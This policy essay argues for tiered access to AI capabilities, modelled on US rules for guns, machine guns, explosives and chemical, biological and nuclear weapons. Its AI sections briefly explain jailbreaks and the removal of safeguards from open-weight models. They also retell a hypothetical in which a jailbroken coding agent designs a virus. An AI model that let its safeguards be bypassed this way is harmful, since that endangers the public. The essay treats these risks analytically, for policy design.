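# Tiered weapons regulation as a template for tiered access to AI capabilities

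## The proposal and the background it needs

United States law regulates weapons in tiers. In most states, an adult who passes a background check can buy a hunting rifle from a gun shop in a single visit. Acquiring a machine gun requires approval from a federal agency and an entry in a federal register. A quarry needs a federal licence or permit to get dynamite, and no private person may possess a nerve agent.

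A similar scheme for artificial intelligence would sort the capabilities of AI systems into tiers, each with its own conditions for access. Anyone could use the capabilities in an open tier, such as drafting a letter or repairing a spreadsheet. Only approved users could use those in a licensed tier; an obvious candidate is finding unknown security holes in other people's software. A closed tier would hold capabilities that no private user should have, such as designing a deadlier virus. The scheme has to sort capabilities rather than products because a single AI model may have abilities that belong in all three tiers.

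The United States already has something like a licensed tier, though nobody designed it. In 2026 the White House intervened over Mythos, an Anthropic model with abilities that bear on national security. Officials had no specific authority to block a release and no set threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Weapons law, by contrast, is an attractive template because it has written classes and some ninety years of federal practice.

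### How people reach an AI model

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces useful text, code or images. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so models leave the category as better ones arrive. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading frontier labs.

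Most people use these models through a company's service, either a chat app or a programming interface (API). The model runs on the company's computers, which receive each user's request and send back an answer. Because the weights never leave the company, it can quickly close an account or change the model's behavior for all users.

The other route is to download the weights. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) explains that the industry calls such models "open-source", meaning that developers can download, use and modify their building blocks. "Open-weight" is more exact. In August 2026 Meta announced that it was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that a version of another model, Muse Spark 1.2, would follow within weeks. Masnick noted that Anthropic had released no open-weight model by July 2026.

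Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving some users help it is able to give. A developer can train the model to decline a request for a nerve-agent recipe, run a second program that scans requests and answers, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. Because none of this removes the underlying ability, the developer can loosen the safeguards for a vaccine laboratory and keep them in place for everyone else. Weapons have no equivalent safeguards, so a dealer who sells the same type of machine gun to two customers cannot limit one of them to single shots.

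Safeguards also fail. A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Nobody needs a jailbreak for an open-weight model. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points out in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that users with the weights can remove the safeguards and adapt the model for malicious purposes.

### The argument from weapons law

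In March 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued for regulating AI like a weapon in "If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?", published in his newsletter, *Noahpinion*. A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over military use of the company's models prompted the piece, but his argument is much broader.

The proposal starts from the premise that a nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because a government that a private militia could defeat can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. A monopoly in Smith's sense still allows millions of privately owned rifles, since no rifle owner can beat an army.

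Smith then uses that premise to explain weapons law. On this account, the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms is limited by how powerful the weapon is, so a citizen can own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. One bomb would not defeat the US military, but it would give its owner "local superiority", since nobody could stop that person from destroying a city. The tank is a shaky example, because federal law taxes and registers a tank's gun as a destructive device but does not ban it outright. Still, the argument works almost as well if tank guns are heavily restricted rather than banned.

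Smith's premise about AI is a forecast that agents will soon be more powerful than any gun, and far more powerful than a tank. Smith reasons that while AI was only a chatbot, it could teach or persuade people to do harm but could not do the harm itself. An agent can, because it uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps on its own, and Smith judged that agents had become reliable in the months before March 2026. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued in January that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the world has been fairly safe from lone killers because few of them had the ability. Amodei worried that AI could supply the missing expertise, while Smith imagines an agent doing the work itself. In one scenario, an angry teenager jailbreaks a coding agent, tells it to design a lethal virus that spreads before it kills, and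 has it find a laboratory to make a sample and mail it. Other scenarios involve cyberattacks that crash cars and false messages that tell military units they are under attack.

The virus scenario requires the safeguards to fail, the design to work, and a laboratory to make the virus for a stranger without asking questions. Controls on laboratories could prevent that last step without regulating AI. The cyber part of the forecast quickly became outdated. In March, Smith suspected that nobody regulated AI agents as weapons because nobody had yet used one as a weapon, much as the world had not seen what airliners could do as weapons before September 2001. By December, Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, could point to a wave of cyberattacks, and took it as evidence that plenty of people would also ask an AI for a pathogen.

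The Noahpinion essay conflates two arguments for restricting agents as the law restricts arms. The first, about the state's monopoly on force, applies to a private company that holds something able to overpower the state, and Smith uses it against Anthropic. It has little to do with the teenager, who could kill millions of people without coming any closer to governing them. The second is that the law should keep very destructive things away from people who may use them. A tiered scheme for the general public rests on this second argument, which someone can accept while rejecting everything Smith writes about the state. Smith objects that the whole population has these tools with no licensing, monitoring or central control, but proposes no tiers and leaves open which of those controls to add, and for which capabilities.

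Smith also raises the most awkward counterexample, which is cars. A driver can kill a crowd with one, but the public may own them because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. Smith grants that keeping ordinary people away from AI agents would likewise give up large productivity gains, but moves on to the guess about novelty without answering this objection.

The car is a problem for any rule that sorts by power alone. If usefulness can keep a deadly machine on general sale, then the right tier for a capability depends on both the harm it makes possible and the good that people would lose if the law restricted it. Two equally dangerous capabilities could then belong in different tiers. However, drivers need a licence, cars carry number plates, and most states require insurance, so the car doesn't quite belong in the open tier either. Nearly every adult who wants to drive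 meets these requirements, which makes the car an example of licensing on a mass scale. The choice between "open like a rifle" and "restricted like a tank" leaves out this possibility.

A reader of the essay gave another example, model aeroplanes, which were once a harmless hobby but led to the drones that now hit oil refineries. Smith replied that the authorities had controlled drones almost from the start, but probably because people found them a nuisance and worried about privacy. Governments may therefore regulate a technology early for reasons that have little to do with the worst harm it can cause.

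### A gun or a nuclear weapon

Other writers place AI in a much lower tier. In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a September 2023 article for the conservative site American Thinker, Dylan Dean responds to people who compare AI to nuclear weapons. Dean accepts that nuclear weapons are safest with a few rational actors who understand that both sides lose a nuclear exchange. Dean believes guns are safer when many people have them, because the best answer to a mass shooter is another armed person and widespread ownership protects people from both criminals and tyrants. Dean thinks intelligence is more like a gun. Dean argues that the Constitution guarantees defendants a lawyer because a contest between an expert and a novice is unfair, and that a second AI system could similarly even the odds against a first. Dean therefore wants open models that anyone can run, and expects regulation to leave AI with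 a few large companies.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made much the same case in August 2026, using the same example of a lawyer. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer (an AI beyond human ability), that person would win in court even when wrong, but that verdicts would be fairer if everybody had one. Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to computer security, where one person with superintelligence could break into almost anything, but people would find and fix the flaws if everybody had it.

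In Open Forum, Wroe turned the same comparison against the plan, arguing that it amounts to giving very big guns to 8.3 billion people and hoping the good ones outshoot the bad, when Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable balance between two players. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg never explains how the plan would handle a harm that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes, such as an engineered pandemic. Both sides have a stake in the debate. Platformer notes that Zuckerberg's policy proposals fit Meta's commercial interests, and its columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

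At the other end of the scale, Reich (2026), a former US labour secretary, compared AI to new nuclear weapons and pathogens, which society does not let corporations invent. Reich, Smith and Dean would agree that weapons come in grades and that AI resembles one of those grades, but they disagree about which. Smith grades weapons by how much one holder can destroy, whereas Dean grades them by whether a second holder can stop the first.

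Dean's test gives different results for different capabilities. In computer security, a second holder of the same model can defend against the first by finding the hole first and closing it, though this may not always work. Against a new virus, a second AI can help to design a vaccine, but people fall ill in the meantime. In Meta's own essay, Zuckerberg partly concedes this difference. He asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk, wants labs to go on reducing it in their models, would put tighter limits on physical materials, and would change course if harmful examples appeared. Wroe overstates this by calling it an exemption from the balance-of-power strategy, but Zuckerberg plainly does not trust wide access alone to deal with pathogens. He would also give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets the final ones, so even this very open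 plan has a higher tier of access for the state.

Some writers reject the weapons scale or use it to measure something else. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union borrows George Orwell's contrast between the tank, which suits despots because it is expensive and hard to make, and the musket, which is "inherently democratic". In his view, language models looked like tanks in 2022 and had since moved some way towards muskets. This scale ranks technologies by who can make and control them, not by how destructive they are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, class AI with electricity and the internet. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy has beaten its rivals in public debate, but stresses that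 a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, whereas the harm from AI comes later, when individuals misuse a model that a company has released. These objections count more against placing AI as a whole in a single tier than against grading its capabilities one by one.

### Rules about items, persons and purposes

A tier needs rules for what belongs in it and who may have access. An item rule depends on what the thing is. Airport security in the United States limits carry-on liquids to containers of 3.4 ounces or less, whoever owns them. A person rule depends on who holds or uses the thing, such as the rule that a bar may serve beer to a customer of 21 but not to one of 20. A purpose rule depends on what the thing is for. American farmers can buy diesel free of road tax for their tractors, but the same fuel is illegal in a truck on the highway, and refiners dye it red so that inspectors can identify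 it.

Most working laws mix the three. The airport rule makes an exception for baby formula, and buying a rifle involves both a legal definition of a rifle and a background check. In AI, an item rule might depend on a model's score in a test of dangerous ability, and a person rule might require an identity check before a company loosens its safeguards. A purpose rule might allow a capability only for vaccine research. People who dislike licensing can still want purpose rules. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* attacks AI licensing as failed gun-control logic but would prohibit the use of AI to run dams and power plants.

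The history of arms control shows that the choice of rule matters when a technology is still changing. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany complied with its wording by releasing chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far, avoids this problem by prohibiting laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. It therefore does not depend on a correct guess about how lasers will develop.

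The purpose of a weapon is easier to judge than the purpose of a request to a chatbot. Experts can examine a laser weapon's design, but a request to find the flaw in a piece of software may read exactly the same whether it comes from the engineer who has to repair the program or from a thief who means to break in.

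## How United States law treats guns, machine guns and explosives

Three main federal laws regulate guns, machine guns and explosives. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers ordinary guns and relies mainly on licensed shops. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934 (NFA), the government approves and registers individual weapons. A 1970 law, which Congress tightened in 2002, covers explosives. Under that law, the government licenses users and inspects the places where they keep their stock. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces all three laws, and states can add stricter rules.

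### Ordinary guns

Anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal dealer's licence. An applicant has to be at least 21, supply fingerprints and a photograph, and have premises that ATF can inspect. Customers face far fewer requirements. Someone buying a hunting rifle shows identification and fills in a form, and the dealer contacts the FBI's background check system or a state agency that uses it. The answer usually comes within minutes. If the FBI hasn't decided after three business days, the dealer may generally complete the sale, although buyers under 21 can face a longer wait.

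The check is a person rule. It screens buyers against a list of people who may not have guns, including convicted felons, fugitives, people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders, and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. It does not cover why the customer wants the rifle or whether they know how to use it. A person on the list who has a gun faces up to 15 years in prison, and lying to a dealer to get one carries up to 10. The government can also shorten the list. A Justice Department rule published in August 2026 restores gun rights to some people with felony convictions, but not to those convicted of violent offences such as domestic violence (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, NPR).

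Within this tier, the rules depend little on how powerful the gun is. Giffords, a gun-control organisation, points out that under federal law an 18-year-old who passes the check can buy a .50 calibre rifle, which is accurate at more than 1,000 yards and can disable a light armoured vehicle.

The record of a sale stays with the shop. The FBI has to destroy its record of an approved buyer within a day, and the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids ATF to set up a general registry of guns, owners or sales. To trace a rifle from a crime scene, ATF therefore asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought it, asks the wholesaler which shop it sold the rifle to, and has the shop look up the customer. The trail often ends with that customer, because federal law doesn't make a private seller get a licence, run a check or keep a record. Some states require a check on private sales.

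All of this depends on dealers doing their paperwork. *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities*, from The Smoking Gun, a news site run by the gun-control group Everytown, reports that ATF inspected 8,472 gun dealers in fiscal year 2025, 1,224 fewer than the year before, and found violations at 44 percent of them. A violation can be a missing date on a form or a sale to a felon, so the figure is better evidence of sloppy records than of guns going to the wrong people.

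### Weapons under the National Firearms Act

The NFA covers six classes of weapon: machine guns, silencers, rifles with a barrel under 16 inches, shotguns with a barrel under 18 inches, destructive devices, and a catch-all class called "any other weapons" (ATF's May 2026 rule, Federal Register, 2026). Destructive devices include rockets and grenades, and the catch-all class includes guns disguised as umbrellas, canes or pens (Everytown, 2026).

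These rules apply to items and define them precisely. A machine gun is a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", and the definition also covers parts made solely to convert another gun into one. Cutting an inch off a 16-inch rifle barrel brings the rifle under the NFA. Ordinary handguns and the standard AR-15 rifle are not covered, and a federal appeals court has called the definition "both highly under- and over-inclusive".

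The NFA also requires a registry, which the law forbids for ordinary guns. The registry lists each weapon with the name and address of the person entitled to have it, and that person must keep proof of registration. Possessing an unregistered NFA weapon can bring ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the weapon. A conviction may also bar the owner from ever having a gun again.

The class of weapon also affects sentencing. Carrying an ordinary gun during a violent crime or a drug deal adds at least five years, while a short-barrelled rifle adds at least ten. A machine gun, a destructive device or a gun fitted with a silencer adds at least 30.

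This tier is now large and widely used. Giffords reports 741,146 registered machine guns as of 2021, and *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026) cites ATF figures of roughly 6.9 million registered silencers. Applications to make or transfer silencers, short-barrelled guns and "any other weapons" rose from 303,859 in 2016 to 810,099 in 2025. These numbers suggest that federal approval can work on a large scale, at least when each decision is simple.

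### Buying a machine gun, step by step

A collector in Texas can buy an M16 made in 1980 from another Texan only if the gun is already on the federal registry and the buyer's state allows private ownership of machine guns. Giffords lists California, Illinois and New York among the states that prohibit it. If the seller lived in another state, the gun would normally have to go through a licensed dealer in Texas first.

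The seller then files an application called a Form 4 with ATF, along with a $200 tax that the buyer usually pays. The form describes the gun, including its calibre, barrel length and serial number. It also identifies the buyer, who supplies fingerprints and a photograph. A copy goes to the local police chief, sheriff or prosecutor.

The copy sent to the police is left over from a stronger check. ATF's *Removing CLEO Notification Under the National Firearms Act* (2026) recounts that an individual buyer used to need a signature from a local law enforcement chief. Some chiefs refused to sign because they feared a lawsuit or disliked private ownership of such weapons. Applicants looked for a friendlier official or set up a trust, which needed no signature, to own the gun. ATF did not run background checks on the people behind a trust, so buyers who used one avoided both the signature and the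 background check.

In 2016 ATF closed that gap by checking the people behind trusts and companies, but it also replaced the police chief's signature with a notice to the chief. ATF knows of no chief who has used the notice to object, and reports that police departments generally throw the notices away. In May 2026 ATF proposed to stop requiring them.

ATF checks the buyer in the same FBI system that gun shops use and confirms whether state and local law allow the weapon. It must refuse if the buyer could not lawfully have the gun. Otherwise the buyer can expect approval, usually after some weeks. The buyer may take the gun home only after approval, which moves the registration to the buyer's name. The buyer needs further permission from ATF to take it to another state, and a later sale requires another Form 4 and another $200.

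A machine gun buyer doesn't have to pass a shooting test, and no federal rule requires a gun safe. The main differences from buying a hunting rifle are the wait, the fingerprints and the permanent record. Private sales of machine guns also get the same scrutiny as sales by a shop, which is not the case for ordinary rifles.

### The 1986 freeze

The collector in Texas cannot buy an M16 made last year. The 1986 law that prohibited a general gun registry also added section 922(o) to title 18 of the United States Code, which makes it a crime to transfer or possess a machine gun. The ban exempts federal, state and local government, including the police, and machine guns that people lawfully owned before 19 May 1986, which they may keep and sell under the NFA procedure.

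Licensed manufacturers can still make new machine guns for government customers or for export. Licensed dealers can hold new ones as samples to show to police departments, but they need a "law letter", the trade's name for evidence that a department wants a demonstration. ATF proposed a simpler version of the letter in May 2026, according to *ATF Proposes Streamlining Machine Gun Transfer Procedures for Licensees* (Faucette, 2026). Under the existing rules, a dealer who leaves the business cannot keep the samples as a private collector.

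Nobody can register an old machine gun late. If a soldier brought one home from the Second World War and never registered it, the gun is contraband, and a grandchild who finds it has no way to make it legal. The legal civilian stock can therefore only shrink, as guns wear out, are destroyed or are handed over to the police.

The registry's count of 741,146 machine guns greatly overstates how many private buyers can acquire, because it also includes guns held by state and local police and licensed businesses. According to figures ATF released in 2016, about 176,000 machine guns were available to private buyers.

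A fixed supply and a growing number of wealthy collectors have pushed up the price of machine guns that private people may buy. A registered M16 of this kind commonly costs $30,000 or more, while a police department can buy a new rifle of the same type for perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. Private buyers pay nearly all of the difference for the gun's place on the registry.

Congress also meant the NFA's tax to deter buyers. In 1934, $200 was worth roughly $5,000 in today's money, enough to put off most of them. Congress never raised the tax, so it now adds less than one percent to the price of a $30,000 gun. The main financial barrier is now the high price caused by the freeze. That price probably keeps machine guns away from most people who might misuse them, but it selects owners by wealth, which has little to do with whether they are safe.

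### A tank with a working gun

A private person can lawfully own a tank with a working main gun if the gun is on the NFA registry and state law allows it, contrary to Noah Smith's example. The buyer must submit the same application and fingerprints, pass the same background check and pay the same $200 tax as for the M16. Federal law does not treat the vehicle itself as a firearm, but it classes the gun as a destructive device because its bore is wider than half an inch and it has no sporting use.

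The 1986 freeze applies only to machine guns, so people can still add new cannons to the registry. A private owner who first gets ATF's approval can build a cannon or restore a disabled one to working order.

Import rules generally keep live tank guns out of private hands, so a tank bought abroad usually arrives with its gun disabled. The machine gun mounted beside the main gun is subject to the freeze. Solid practice shot needs no registration, but each shell with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive is itself a destructive device and requires a separate application and $200 tax. The owner would also need to follow the explosives rules.

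A private buyer who completes the paperwork can get a cannon made this year but not a machine gun made this year, which is odd if the tiers are supposed to follow destructive power.

### Explosives

Guns last for decades, so a register of individual guns and owners makes sense. But a quarry buys dynamite by the crate and uses it up, so federal law concentrates on the people who handle explosives and the buildings where they store them.

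Federal explosives law covers any chemical compound, mixture or device whose main or common purpose is to explode. ATF's *Explosives* names black powder, safety fuses and the mixtures of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil used in mining. Makers, importers and dealers need a federal licence, and people who only use explosives need a permit.

Until 2003, a buyer who stayed within one state could often buy explosives without a permit by filling in a form at the seller's counter. Congress ended that with the Safe Explosives Act of 2002. Starting on 24 May 2003, ATF's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003) required everyone who receives explosives to hold a licence or permit. It also created a "limited permit" for occasional users, such as a farmer who blasts tree stumps. Holders can receive explosives up to six times a year, and only from suppliers in their own state.

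An applicant company must name the "responsible persons" who direct its use of explosives, and they must supply fingerprints and photographs. It must also name the employees who will handle explosives, so that ATF can check them. ATF has up to 90 days to decide on the application. The list of people who may not have explosives resembles the list for guns but excludes more foreign citizens. The procedure is stricter than the one for machine guns in one respect, because employees need clearance just to handle explosives at work.

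The storage rules for explosives have no counterpart in federal gun law. Explosives must be kept in a locked store, called a magazine, that meets construction standards and stands a minimum distance from houses, roads and railways. The required distance increases with the amount of explosive stored. The business must have the magazine inspected at least once every seven days and keep a running record of what goes in and out. It must report a theft or loss to ATF and the local police within 24 hours of discovering it. ATF investigators regularly inspect the magazines and records of licence and permit holders without a warrant.

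Dealing in explosives without a licence, or possessing them while on the prohibited list, carries up to ten years in prison. Breaking only the storage rules carries up to one year.

The explosives rules have exceptions based on purpose and quantity. A hobbyist needs no permit to buy up to 50 pounds of commercial black powder for antique guns. Target shooters use "binary" explosives, whose two parts are unregulated until they are mixed. A person may mix them on the spot for personal use without a licence, but the storage and transport rules apply to the mixture.

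The 2003 rule was officially interim, and ATF took 23 years to finalize it, but the delay did little harm because the interim rule was binding throughout. The final version took effect on 26 October 2026, together with a rule on annual notices to local fire authorities about stored explosives. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) observed that ATF was proposing to loosen explosives rules at the same time, with comments on two storage proposals due by 24 November.

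Explosives licensing may be a closer model for AI access than gun sales. A company that uses a hosted AI model returns to its supplier repeatedly, as a quarry does for explosives, and the supplier can stop serving a customer that loses its permit.

### How registration of silencers lapsed

The NFA's controls on its middle tier of weapons broke down between July 2025 and October 2026, although Congress never voted to end registration. On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the tax on making or transferring silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "any other weapons" to $0 from January 2026. The tax on machine guns and destructive devices stayed at $200. The Act left the registration rules in place for all six classes, and ATF confirmed in a May 2026 rule that they were still in force.

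Gun groups, manufacturers and, eventually, 15 states challenged the registration requirement for the untaxed weapons. In August 2026, Judge James Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for them in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*.

The federal government can act only under powers that the Constitution gives it. Congress relied on its power to tax when it passed the NFA in 1934, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1937 because registration helped to collect the tax. Hendrix reasoned that a tax has to raise at least some revenue. With the tax at zero, registering a silencer no longer helped to collect anything, so the registration requirement had lost its legal basis. On this reasoning, a tax of a few dollars might have saved the requirement.

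The government replied that registration still helped to collect a separate annual tax on firearms businesses, and that Congress could in any case have required registration under its power over interstate commerce. Hendrix rejected the first argument and answered the second by finding that Congress had relied on the taxing power alone.

The commerce ruling is open to dispute, because the Supreme Court has long held that a law can be valid even if Congress did not name the power behind it. Higher courts might well have disagreed with Hendrix, but the Justice Department chose not to appeal. According to Diaz, the department had been defending the NFA in similar cases in Missouri and Kentucky. Hendrix did not decide whether registration violates the Second Amendment.

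The ruling protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. On 9 October ATF extended that protection to everyone as a matter of enforcement policy. It dropped the federal application, approval and registration requirements for the untaxed weapons, according to its announcement, reprinted in WBIW's *ATF issues guidance on National Firearms Act transfers for short-barreled rifles* (2026). The NFA still applies in full to machine guns and destructive devices.

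ATF's director told the Associated Press that a single national approach would avoid a confusing patchwork. But ATF still requires registration in about 15 states whose own laws depend on the federal process (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*).

Elsewhere, the law now treats a silencer much like a hunting rifle. A customer at a shop fills in the standard form and passes the background check. But Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*, points out that people can now trade these items without a background check in states that do not require one for private sales.

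The new freedom is precarious because the statute has not changed, and anyone who buys an unregistered silencer today is relying on the current administration's promise not to prosecute. ATF warns in its guidance that enforcement could resume if Congress brought back a tax, a court overturned the ruling or the department reversed its position. Unregistered silencers would then be contraband, and their owners would generally have no way to register them.

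The episode shows a risk in copying the NFA for AI. Congress could base an AI licence on its power over interstate commerce, since companies sell access to their models across state lines, and it would be wise to state that basis in the law. Even then, a later administration could decline to enforce the licensing requirement.

### The machine gun ban in court

The *Silencer Shop* reasoning does not apply to machine guns, because the $200 tax on them survives. A Texas gun club and three of its fellow plaintiffs are separately challenging the 1986 freeze. They want to modify their own guns in ways that section 922(o) prohibits, and they argue that Congress's power over interstate commerce does not extend to work that never leaves the state.

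The plaintiffs in *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026) asked the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to hear the case without first going through the usual three-judge panel. The court refused on 4 November by nine votes to eight.

The vote was procedural, so it did not uphold the ban, and the eight judges in the minority did not necessarily want to strike it down. But Judge Andrew Oldham, joined by one colleague, wrote that he knew of no historical justification for banning machine guns. He added that the ban on gun possession by felons at least mentions interstate commerce, while section 922(o) does not. The full court had already agreed to reconsider the felon ban, and Oldham saw no good reason to leave out the machine gun ban.

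If the freeze ended, the NFA would still require approval, registration and the $200 tax for each machine gun. Manufacturers could sell new ones to approved private buyers, and the $30,000 price of an old M16 would probably fall sharply.

### The European Union's categories

The European Union also sorts guns into classes, but it requires more of owners. Its firearms directive sets minimum standards, which member states can exceed. Private people generally may not own Category A weapons, which include automatic guns and some semi-automatic guns when fitted with large magazines. Museums and collectors can get exemptions under strict conditions. Category B guns, which include most handguns, require authorisation from the state. Owners must declare Category C guns, which include many bolt-action hunting rifles, to the authorities.

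Owning even a category C rifle requires "good cause", such as hunting or target shooting, and the state records the gun and its owner in a computerised register. American federal law does not require a reason to buy a hunting rifle, and it forbids ATF to keep such a register.

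## Bans on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and their exceptions

Federal law allows a private citizen with enough money and patience to own a machine gun or a working cannon, but it does not approve private owners of nerve agents, plague bombs or nuclear warheads. The NFA's definition of a destructive device still includes poison gas bombs, but registering one would not make it lawful.

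These bans are harder to write than gun laws because factories, farms and hospitals routinely use the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known, and doctors inject it as Botox. Congress therefore had to ban the weapons while still allowing people with a good reason to have the materials.

### The three statutes

The biological ban, section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, dates from 1990. It makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", punishable by up to life in prison. The section doesn't list specific agents. It defines "for use as a weapon" as any purpose other than preventing disease, protection, genuine research or another peaceful aim. Possessing the same anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal in one laboratory and a serious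 crime in another.

Purpose is hard to prove, and in October 2001, weeks after someone mailed anthrax spores to newsrooms and senators, Congress added a lesser offence that depends less on the holder's intent. It carries up to ten years in prison for knowingly possessing an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. A vaccine researcher can explain a few vials of anthrax culture but would struggle to explain several kilograms of dried spores. The offence does not cover germs in their natural surroundings, so a rancher with anthrax in the soil does not commit it.

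The 1990 act of the US Congress made the government's task even easier when it wanted only to confiscate the material, because in some forfeiture cases the owner had to show that the agent had a peaceful purpose and that its type and quantity were reasonable.

Under the US ban, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends partly on what its holder intends to do with it. The US Code's *Prohibited activities* (section 229) makes it a crime to develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. The US Code's *Definitions* (1999) counts any toxic chemical or its precursors (the ingredients for making it) as a chemical weapon, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. A drum of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore not a chemical weapon, but it becomes one if its owner intends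 to gas people with it. Offenders can be imprisoned for any term of years, and if somebody dies, they can be sentenced to death or life imprisonment.

The rule for nuclear weapons is much blunter. The Atomic Energy Act, now in title 42 of the US Code, bars anyone from knowingly helping to develop, make, possess or use an atomic weapon, inside or outside the United States. The ban exempts the government's own weapons work but not private research. Violators face at least 25 years in prison and a fine of up to $2 million.

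This is an item rule, although its definition refers to purpose. The US Code (2023) defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to develop a weapon. An engineer can judge that from the design, much as an expert can judge whether a laser was built to blind people, so the holder's private intentions hardly matter. A power reactor also uses atomic energy, but a company may own one with a federal licence.

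### A number that nearly caught the vaccine

In 2004 Congress wrote another item rule, for variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Only people acting under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services may possess it. Anyone else who does faces at least 25 years in prison, the same minimum as for an atomic weapon. Congress explained in the law that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to possess the virus without explicit government authorisation.

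When Congress banned smallpox virus, it defined the virus to include any derivative of the main strain with more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, presumably so that nobody could escape the ban by altering the virus slightly. But scientists make smallpox vaccine from vaccinia, a milder relative, and by at least one method of comparison, vaccinia and similar viruses might also exceed 85 percent. A federal biosecurity advisory board wanted Congress to repeal the section because it thought genetic similarity alone could not define a dangerous agent.

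The Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) solved the problem without changing the law. Its lawyers concluded that a "derivative" had to be made by people from the smallpox virus or its components, so natural relatives fell outside the ban however similar their genes were. The law still sets a threshold for genetic similarity, but it now matters only for viruses made in this way.

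### The three chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their intended purpose, as section 229 does. It also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical plants. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

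That sentence mattered in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. No schedule listed the Novichoks at the time, but using one as a weapon already broke the treaty. Member countries added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, which brought them under the rules on declaration and inspection.

A chemical's schedule depends on both its danger and its usefulness. The Annex reserves Schedule 1 for chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and "little or no use" for anything the treaty allows. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk and are not made in large quantities by industry, while Schedule 3 chemicals may be produced commercially in large quantities.

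| Schedule | Examples | Annual amount a site must declare | Annual amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Over 100 grams | Over 100 grams |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |

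The amounts come from *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) has the same declaration levels for Schedule 2, and also sets the inspection levels at ten times the declaration levels. A site has to count the Schedule 2 chemicals it processes and consumes as well as those it produces.

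A chemical's tier depends on how useful it is as well as how much harm it can do. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but the Chemical Weapons Convention puts it in the least restrictive schedule because plastics makers need huge amounts of it. A plant can make 29 tonnes of phosgene a year without declaring any of it.

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are far tighter. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* permits them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection (testing gas masks, for example), and only in types and quantities that such work justifies. No country may hold more than one tonne in all. But a research laboratory can make less than 100 grams a year without declaring it, according to the treaty text from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. That could be thousands of lethal doses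 of a nerve agent. The threshold affects only the duty to declare, so making even one gram to poison someone is still banned.

Trade rules are tiered in the same way. An American company that exports any quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical has to notify the Commerce Department, normally 45 days ahead, and may ship only to a country that has joined the treaty. It can export Schedule 3 chemicals to countries that haven't joined if the importing government certifies how the buyer will use them.

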